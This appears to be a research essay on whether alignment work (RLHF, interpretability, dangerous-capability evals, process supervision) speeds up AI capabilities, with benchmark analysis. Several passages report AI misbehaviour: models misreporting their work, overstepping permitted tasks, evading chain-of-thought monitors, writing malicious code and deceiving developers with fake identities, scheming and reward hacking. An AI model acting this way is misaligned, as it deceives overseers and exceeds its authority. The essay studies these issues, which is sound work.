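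One commenter found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed much better on the day it came out. Others pointed out that the two models may also have had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Text-davinci-002 is also a questionable substitute for RLHF, because its training used human ratings to choose which answers to imitate, and some people would count that as a form of RLHF. If OpenAI's alignment work produced both methods, a small gap between them is little evidence of where the company would have been with neither.

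A better test came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot became notorious for being hostile to users. The writer Gwern guessed, without inside information, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method had produced something no company could sell, and that RLHF had therefore mattered a lot. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, though neither had gone through full RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet against it.

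The Sydney case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods. Still, it draws attention to a chatbot's worst answers, which average scores miss and which a company worries about when deciding whether to release it. A method that is only slightly better on ordinary questions could be much better at preventing those answers. Imitation may have been nearly as good at making a model useful, but not at making it safe to release to the public.

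Habryka also asked why, if RLHF was bound to happen, nobody else had done it. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It was nearer two and a half years, which helps his case. In that time, he said, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had shown him the commercial consequences. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

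Neither of them can show what Schulman would have done. A few weeks seems the most reasonable estimate of the speedup from releasing ChatGPT. The speedup from RLHF itself could possibly be several months, if Habryka is right about Sydney and about the lack of other teams.

That has to be weighed against whatever RLHF did for safety. Christiano had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But his estimate of how large models would have to be before these methods gave interesting results was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He concedes that this is the best argument that his work had little impact. He thinks the strongest argument that it did harm is about safety-minded people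 helping to train large language models at all, and that RLHF is a minor part of that.

### From studying transformers to replacing them

Interpretability has also fed into capability research. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Catherine Olsson, studied parts of transformers called *induction heads*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts whatever followed it. If a document has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model follow "Ada" with "Lovelace". Olsson's team argued that this kind of ability explains most of what transformers can learn from the text in front of them.

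Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used that finding to design a competitor to the transformer. A transformer compares each word with every earlier word, a process called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. A *state space model* reads through the text once and keeps a running summary:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

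Here $u_i$ is the current word in numerical form, $x_i$ is the summary after reading it, and $y_i$ is the output. Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Such models handle long texts with little computation, but they were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small versions of both kinds of model on the task of an induction head. The model reads 30 symbols, including a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In a harder task, associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs of symbols and, given one symbol, recall its partner.

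The existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues built a layer, called H3, specifically to pass. It makes three versions of the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them like this, where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

Suppose the text pairs the letter *a* with the number 3. When 3 arrives, the inner part, $\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}$, still holds the *a* that came just before it. The inner multiplication then passes the 3 to $\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}$, which stores it for the rest of the text. When *a* appears again, multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the 3 as the prediction.

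The last column of the results table shows perplexity on ordinary web text for larger models, with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
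| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and interpretability clearly helped to show what was missing. But the best results came from mixed models that kept two layers of ordinary attention. With those layers, the older Gated State Spaces design also beat the transformer, and H3's advantage over it fell from 3 points of perplexity to 0.2. Gated State Spaces also did worse than S4D on both small tasks but better on web text, so doing well on those tasks doesn't guarantee doing well on language. The mixed H3 model could generate text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, which might matter more commercially than a small gain in perplexity.

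Transformers still dominate, so H3 itself has probably not brought AGI much closer, though designs descended from it might. It matters as an early example of what Soares warned about in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability and thinks it is among the best research that many people can do in small steps. At the time, he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever understood AI well enough to make a significant difference to safety, it would come across serious capability improvements first. He wanted researchers to stop publishing before then and share their results only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capabilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* expresses a similar concern.

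A commenter on Soares's warning had doubted it because only two papers, both from the same lab, seemed to have used interpretability to improve language models. Most progress had come from scale and from trying out changes to see what worked. But others had persuaded the commenter that this could change. As models become more expensive, so does trial and error, and researchers may use interpretability to decide what to try.

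Some people would welcome that. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the hope of Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, that engineers will one day know why AI works well enough to design it deliberately, and will then understand its failures better too. The company Goodfire also aims for "intentionally designed systems" in *on optimism for interpretability*. H3 is a modest example of deliberate design, and it shows that such design doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand. Fu and colleagues could explain exactly how one layer might recall a pair of symbols, but once a network of such layers has learned from a huge body of text, nobody knows what most of it is doing, just as with a transformer. They had designed the layer to be capable, and nothing in the design made the trained network easier to inspect.

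Secrecy also has a downside. Another commenter argued that interpretability will mostly consist of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. That commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone who built a model could look inside it and did. Six months is far more than the speedup Christiano or Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. The trade might still be a good one, but only if the tools reveal the faults that matter, and someone who shares Soares's view of serial time would want evidence of that before accepting it.

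### Tests that give people ideas

Publishing a description of safety tests can speed up AI, even when the organisation that ran them sells nothing. ARC Evals, now called METR, checks whether AI models have dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals tested whether the model could act as an autonomous agent, and OpenAI described the tests in its safety report. Toran Bruce Richards, who created AutoGPT, later told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him.

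ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, and noted that the developers of LangChain, another tool for building such agents, had started earlier and independently. Even so, ARC Evals withheld the complete records of what the agents did, and a more detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses, from its next published study of language-model agents. Other safety researchers could ask for access, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI labs and policymakers.

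ARC Evals limited what it published even though its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced overall risk and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. It based this guess partly on Christiano's argument that language-model agents are a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. But some people who had reviewed a draft were seriously worried, and ARC Evals decided to be cautious while there was no consensus.

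That seems a sensible way to handle a disagreement, since an organisation can publish withheld material later but can't withdraw what it has already published. It would not have stopped AutoGPT, though, because Richards needed only the idea that a language model could run in a loop and pursue a goal, and he got that from a short public description. Withholding detailed records might slow down someone trying to make an agent work well. Keeping the idea from Richards would have meant not disclosing what GPT-4 had been asked to do, and then the public wouldn't have learned what the tests were for.

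### The model that OpenAI held back

In 2026, poor alignment delayed a major product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but it shelved the model on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

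The faults may have been connected with an improvement in persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. A training method that made a model persistent without making it overstep would have removed the trade-off, and OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 on time. Such a method would be an alignment windfall by Brady's definition, but it would also have put a more capable agent on the market sooner.

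The delay was short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have come out in October. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models during those weeks because of an incident with a different model, so alignment problems may not explain all of the delay.

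This weakens the main doubt about risk compensation, which was whether AI companies hold anything back for safety. OpenAI has now held back a model that it had already announced internally for a particular month, while Anthropic launched a rival model on the same day. For a company in that position, better alignment does lead to an earlier release. (Commercial motives probably played a part too, since few customers want an agent that misreports its work.)

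OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, which was more capable but not clearly better aligned. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with less computing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the safety report that came with the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

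GPT-6.2 is also the first model OpenAI has released that reached OpenAI's "High" danger level for the ability to improve AI. So the alignment work needed to release it could speed up AI research directly, as well as by bringing in money. It's unclear by how much, because a company's own researchers can use a model that hasn't been released, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had already been using the GPT-6.2 models internally.

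The value of an earlier release also depends on whether the tests measure the right thing. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its permitted scope. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated the conditions of an earlier incident, GPT-6 wrote malicious code for a software project it had no permission to touch and invented fake identities to deceive the developers, Transformer reports. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate the original incident, was not encouraged that particular kinds of bad behaviour fell from a high rate to almost zero in OpenAI's tests. He suspected that the company had covered up specific problems without changing the drives behind them. If he is right, this kind of alignment work brings the release forward without reducing the more serious danger.

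## Can a safety gain be told apart from a capability gain?

A model's safety scores can improve because its developers made it safer or because it became more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a way to tell the two causes apart. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, which means making a model safer than ordinary progress would have made it.

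One of their examples is anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Programs that classify photographs tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, even if nobody is working on it. A researcher changes the balance between safety and capability by improving anomaly detection while accuracy stays the same, but not by building a more accurate classifier that also detects anomalies better. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both accuracy and anomaly detection, so that readers can see which of these happened.

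Safety and capability have no common unit, so it would be a mistake to calculate a ratio between them, even though the balance is sometimes described as one. If a safety score rises from 20 to 30 and a capability score from 100 to 120, the ratio improves, but the new system is more capable and may be more dangerous overall. It is more useful to ask how safe a model of that capability would normally be.

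### One number for capability

To answer that, researchers need a measure of capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built one from 12 ordinary benchmarks, which include school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. (Hendrycks was one of the colleagues.) They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text. After putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, they gave each model a weighted sum of its results:

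$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $B$ is the table of results, with one row per model, and $PC_1$ is the set of weights that makes the models' totals differ as much as possible. A model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others, so the results can be summarized fairly well by a single number. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

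Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capability is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. They counted anything below 40% as low. They also compared each safety ranking with the computing power used to train the models. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

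| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
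| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

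Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for windfalls, because RLHF trains models to please human judges. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, even without such training. A higher preference score may therefore reflect a better-aligned model or just a bigger one. Ouyang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also comparing InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same size, but their judges could still have been rewarding competence as well as alignment.

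The negative figures are more worrying for anyone who hopes safety will come with capability. In this sample, more capable models were more sycophantic. The trend was almost as strong among base models, at −65.6%, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. The weapons result is unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. To raise that score, a developer has to suppress the knowledge rather than make the model smarter.

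#### Two ways to score confidence

Even for a single property, the choice of score can decide whether it measures safety or capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right when it has that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

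$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1 - p_c)\big]$$

The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. Another model is always 95% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better, at $0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925$. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and the calibration error alone.

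They recommend benchmarks like the second one, which control for capability by design. But they warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A very weak model might do well on a jailbreak test only because it can't carry out the harmful request.

### What later studies found

Later results suggest that "safety" isn't a single quantity in the way that capability nearly is. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks to see whether those with the same label rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually do, but those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often have correlations near or below zero. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmarks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and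 finds much the same among the benchmarks that had passed their test. Three jailbreak benchmarks agree closely with one another, but many of the other pairs correlate very little. A company that improves one of these scores may therefore not improve the others.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, and concludes that making models smarter doesn't make them safer. It measures capability by a model's rating on the LMArena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a test of alignment. People can use the leaderboard for either purpose because its users vote for the answer they prefer, and they like answers that are both competent and cooperative.

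The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, finds a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment among its first 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 newer ones. For all 40 together it is −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could still be about −0.45. On one jailbreak test, half of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could no longer be used to compare those models. These results suggest that Ren and colleagues were right to advise repeating their measurements as training methods change. Their 2024 figures are good evidence that capability can be mistaken for safety, but a poor guide to which current benchmarks have this problem.

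### Comparing designs at equal capability

A high correlation also doesn't mean that every gain on a benchmark is only a capability gain. In an example with invented numbers, developers build AI in two ways, the usual way and a checkable way, and test a small and a large version of each.

| Design | Capability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, small | 40 | 50 |
| Usual, large | 60 | 70 |
| Checkable, small | 40 | 65 |
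| Checkable, large | 60 | 85 |

Safety rises with capability in both designs. The correlation across the four systems is 89%, about the same as for QuALITY, so Ren and colleagues' test would classify this benchmark as mostly measuring capability. Yet the checkable design scores 15 points higher at each level of capability. The correlation does not show this gain from safer design, which is visible only when comparing equally capable systems.

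Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on problems that more capable models will solve anyway. This is sensible if nothing terrible happens before those models arrive. In the example, the checkable design scores 85 at a capability of 60. If the trend continues, the usual design would need a capability of 75 to reach the same score, and at that level its failures could do more damage.

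Comparing systems at equal capability shows which is safer, but any capability lost in making them safer needs a separate figure. Huang and colleagues' experiments on safety training happen to include such a comparison. Three of their models scored 40 or 41% on GPQA, a science test, but they gave harmful answers to different shares of harmful questions: 16.7% for the original model, 6.3% for the DeepSeek model after training in flat refusals, and 30.5% for the LIMO model after milder safety training. The DeepSeek model was the safest of the three, but its safety training had lowered its GPQA accuracy by about 15 points, which a company might not accept.

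*Safety, or Just Capability?* also finds that models with similar capability scores differ in safety from one company to another. Design may not be the reason, because companies vary in many other ways. A better experiment would start two designs from the same base model, give them the same data and computing power, and change only the feature meant to make one of them safer.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep comparing results at matched capability. Early work on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. BBQ, a bias test, includes a set of questions that mainly measures ordinary comprehension and clearly presents it as a point of comparison. Google DeepMind still reported results on that set as a safety measure. Benchmarks that automatically control for capability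 are harder to misuse, but they can't replace comparisons at matched capability, because a design might improve a property that also improves with scale. An outside evaluator who requires such comparisons before accepting a claim would probably work better than a convention among researchers.

Two systems with the same overall capability score can be good at different things. Ought hopes to show this with AI that is better at policy analysis than at persuasion. In Ren and colleagues' data, the single capability score leaves about 29% of the variation among chat models unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, but some may reflect differences in skills that would allow an AI to be unusually good at whatever safety requires.

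### Speeding up only what alignment research needs

In 2026, people worried about AI risk were debating whether to use that room deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for it in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They expect that people will eventually have to let AIs do nearly all the work of aligning more advanced AIs and deciding how to handle the risks. They think it is safest to do this with the weakest AIs that are good enough, because weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate). They regard a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but they suspect there may be no better option.

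An AI that can take over safety work needs skills that companies may neglect, such as reasoning about confusing questions where nobody can check the answer, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. If AIs lag in these skills, people have to wait for a more capable and more dangerous model before they can hand the work over. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AIs to become able to do all safety work earlier, relative to when they become dangerous in other ways. They accept that some general speedup may be unavoidable.

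In another invented example, AI that can do alignment research as well as the best experts is due in 33 months, and AI that could seize power is due in 36. A training programme brings the research AI forward by nine months, to month 24. The table shows what happens if some of that speedup carries over to the AI that could seize power.

| Share of the speedup that carries over | Dangerous AI arrives in month | Months of AI research before then |
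|---|---|---|
| No programme | 36 | 3 |
| None | 36 | 12 |
| One-third | 33 | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 30 | 6 |
| All | 27 | 3 |

People who expect AIs to do most of the alignment work will judge the programme by the last column and favour it unless nearly everything carries over. Those who depend on human research, or are trying to negotiate a pause, will see only a loss in the middle column.

Greenblatt and Stastny think AIs no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast. At 30 times human speed, one of the 25-year pieces of serial work in Nate Soares's model would take ten months, which fits only in the row where nothing carries over. This also assumes that the work is nearly all thinking and that people can trust the AI doing it.

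In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests that an AI with good enough strategic judgment might realise that it is too dangerous for AIs to build ever more capable successors, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier to improve because the goal is clearer and developers can build on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train. He wants AIs to advise and persuade people rather than refuse the work on their own, since a company would probably treat a refusal as a fault and train it away.

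Dai warns that his proposal could backfire if the AIs aren't aligned, because better strategic ability would help them take over. One commenter expected strategic ability to improve along with general capability whether or not anyone worked on it. Another pointed out that plenty of people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate everyone else.

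#### The case against

Critics of these proposals think that much the same weaknesses in current AIs hold back both alignment and capability research. These AIs have poor judgment, struggle with messy conceptual questions, and are unreliable when there is no clear right answer. This makes them less useful for inventing a better training method as well as for aligning a model. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* is more hopeful but reaches a similar view. If the main danger is slop (AI work that looks good but isn't), then capability researchers and alignment researchers both want to get rid of it. Allies would then be easy to find, but it would be hard to help one kind of research without helping the other.

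Critics also expect narrow training to have broad effects. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Chain-of-thought prompting helped with many kinds of tasks and led to today's reasoning models.

Critics also doubt that lack of skill is the obstacle. People can't hand alignment research to an AI they don't trust, however good it is at philosophy, and nobody can yet reliably stop models from flattering users or breaking their developers' rules. So these critics would rather work directly on making AI trustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that a scheming AI would ruin the plan, and for most of their essay they assume that somebody has solved that problem separately. They expect companies to fix the alignment faults that show up quickly in ordinary use, leaving those that appear only on long tasks nobody can check.

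Supporters say this work is worth doing because companies have neglected these skills and outsiders could make real progress. But they may also say it won't speed up AI because companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. It is hard to believe both if the skills overlap with those needed for AI research.

A supporter could reply that companies neglect philosophy because it doesn't make money and is hard to grade, so easy improvements remain only there. That is consistent only if the improvements stay in philosophy. If they spread, an outsider has given companies something useful that they weren't going to develop soon, and the neglect makes the side effect larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave similar advice in 2022 to researchers who wanted to advance capabilities in order to study safety. They said that general capabilities weren't neglected, and that safety researchers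 could leave that work to the rest of the field and use the results later.

#### What would settle it

So the dispute depends heavily on how narrow such training can be. One critic has said they would change their mind if shown examples of it improving a narrow skill without any underlying mechanism that could improve other skills. Researchers could look for this by training one copy of a model on the kind of reasoning that alignment needs and another for just as long on ordinary material, then comparing the two on alignment research, AI engineering and deception. If the first copy were much better at alignment research but almost no better at the other two, that would support Greenblatt and Stastny. The result would need to hold for models of several sizes, because training that improves only a narrow skill in a small model might improve others in a large one.

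Progress on alignment research is hard to measure because experts can take months or years to judge it. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest keeping papers on an already explored field, such as string theory, out of an AI's training data and then testing the AI on that field. They also suggest testing whether an AI can rediscover findings from unpublished conceptual research, which it can't have read.

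Even a clear result of this kind would apply only to the trained model. The training method could still spread, as chain-of-thought prompting did, if somebody applied it to AI engineering problems instead of philosophical ones. Researchers can test whether the method works on engineering problems, but that is capability research, and if it succeeds they would have to keep the method secret. Testing on small models would be safer but less informative about the large models that companies would want to use it on.

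## Do safer designs stay safer under competition?

Companies have had several years to decide whether process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, is worth paying for. The research organization Ought expected that on tasks where people can check the results, training on results would produce more capable systems than process supervision. Mathematics is the clearest example, and researchers have tried both kinds of training on it.

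### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write solutions to the training problems, and trained it on the solutions that reached the right number. For the process version, they trained it to imitate complete solutions that people had written.

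At test time, the model made 96 attempts at each problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. They had trained an outcome reward model to predict whether an attempt would end in the right number, and a process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

Uesato and colleagues counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind the right ones. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical step "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

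| Training | How the solution is chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
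| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but faulty reasoning was much more common in the one trained only on right answers. A company that checks only answers would see little reason to pay for human solutions, which take hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, when an answer key takes one to four.

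The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little because people checked only 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. The 11.4% in the second row would be 4.8% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough.

The outcome reward model was not trained on labels for individual steps, yet its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, and matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant trained to get high ratings from its users may do better by manipulating them. So mathematics is probably where process supervision adds least to safety and where outcome supervision is easiest.

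Good reasoning did have some commercial value. When the model using a process reward model could decline the 30% of questions it was least sure of, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on those it answered. The reduction was about fivefold for models trained to imitate human solutions, compared with threefold for the one trained only on right answers. A tutoring company might pay for that. But Uesato and colleagues note that a developer designing a computer chip can measure its area and power consumption directly, whereas process supervision would need experts in chip layout.

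### OpenAI's claim of a negative tax

OpenAI reported a much bigger advantage the following year in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used harder problems, from the competition-level MATH dataset, and a stronger model, the original GPT-4 before any RLHF. They also collected far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

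The process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. It scored a whole solution of $T$ steps by multiplying these together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

A solution with four steps at 90% each scores 0.66. If the third step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.15, so one bad step is enough to give an otherwise convincing solution a low score.

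GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%. On calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams too recent to have been in the training data, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. It labelled the same solutions for both process and outcome supervision, and they trained small reward models on those labels. Process supervision worked better at every quantity of data. A little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which may explain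 why Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added "at least in the math domain". Both said it was unknown how far the result would extend.

Even within mathematics, the claim goes further than the experiment. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not try to improve the model that wrote the solutions, and used the reward models only to choose among finished ones. They showed that process supervision produces a better judge, but not that a model trained by that judge becomes more capable. They also measured accuracy, not safety. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said that the experiments were about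 capabilities and that the link to safety was only an analogy. The reason for expecting more safety came from Ought's argument, which the experiment did not test.

An alignment tax includes cost, and the labels cost money. Checking a million solutions against an answer key costs almost nothing, whereas people had to read all those steps. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions for people to label made the labels 2.6 times as efficient, but they still weren't free. OpenAI's method gave better results and cost more to run. Whether that is a negative tax depends on what else the money could have bought.

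In 2024, AE Studio went further and called OpenAI's o1 the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. o1 was OpenAI's first model to write a long chain of thought before answering, and it did much better than its predecessor at mathematics and at resisting jailbreaks. But a commenter pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't said whether it rewarded o1's individual steps. o1 was therefore good evidence for the benefits of long written reasoning, but it didn't show which kind of reward had produced that reasoning.

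### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A simple program checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not reward the reasoning itself. Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model, and they wanted to see what ways it would develop on its own.

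For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This number applies to the whole answer, so an answer like the one about the face masks would get the same +1.7 as one with flawless reasoning, and training would encourage both.

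R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its own work and go back when an approach failed.

Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which are trained to judge each step of a model's reasoning, but gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Process reward models are also prone to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, so the company has to keep retraining them.

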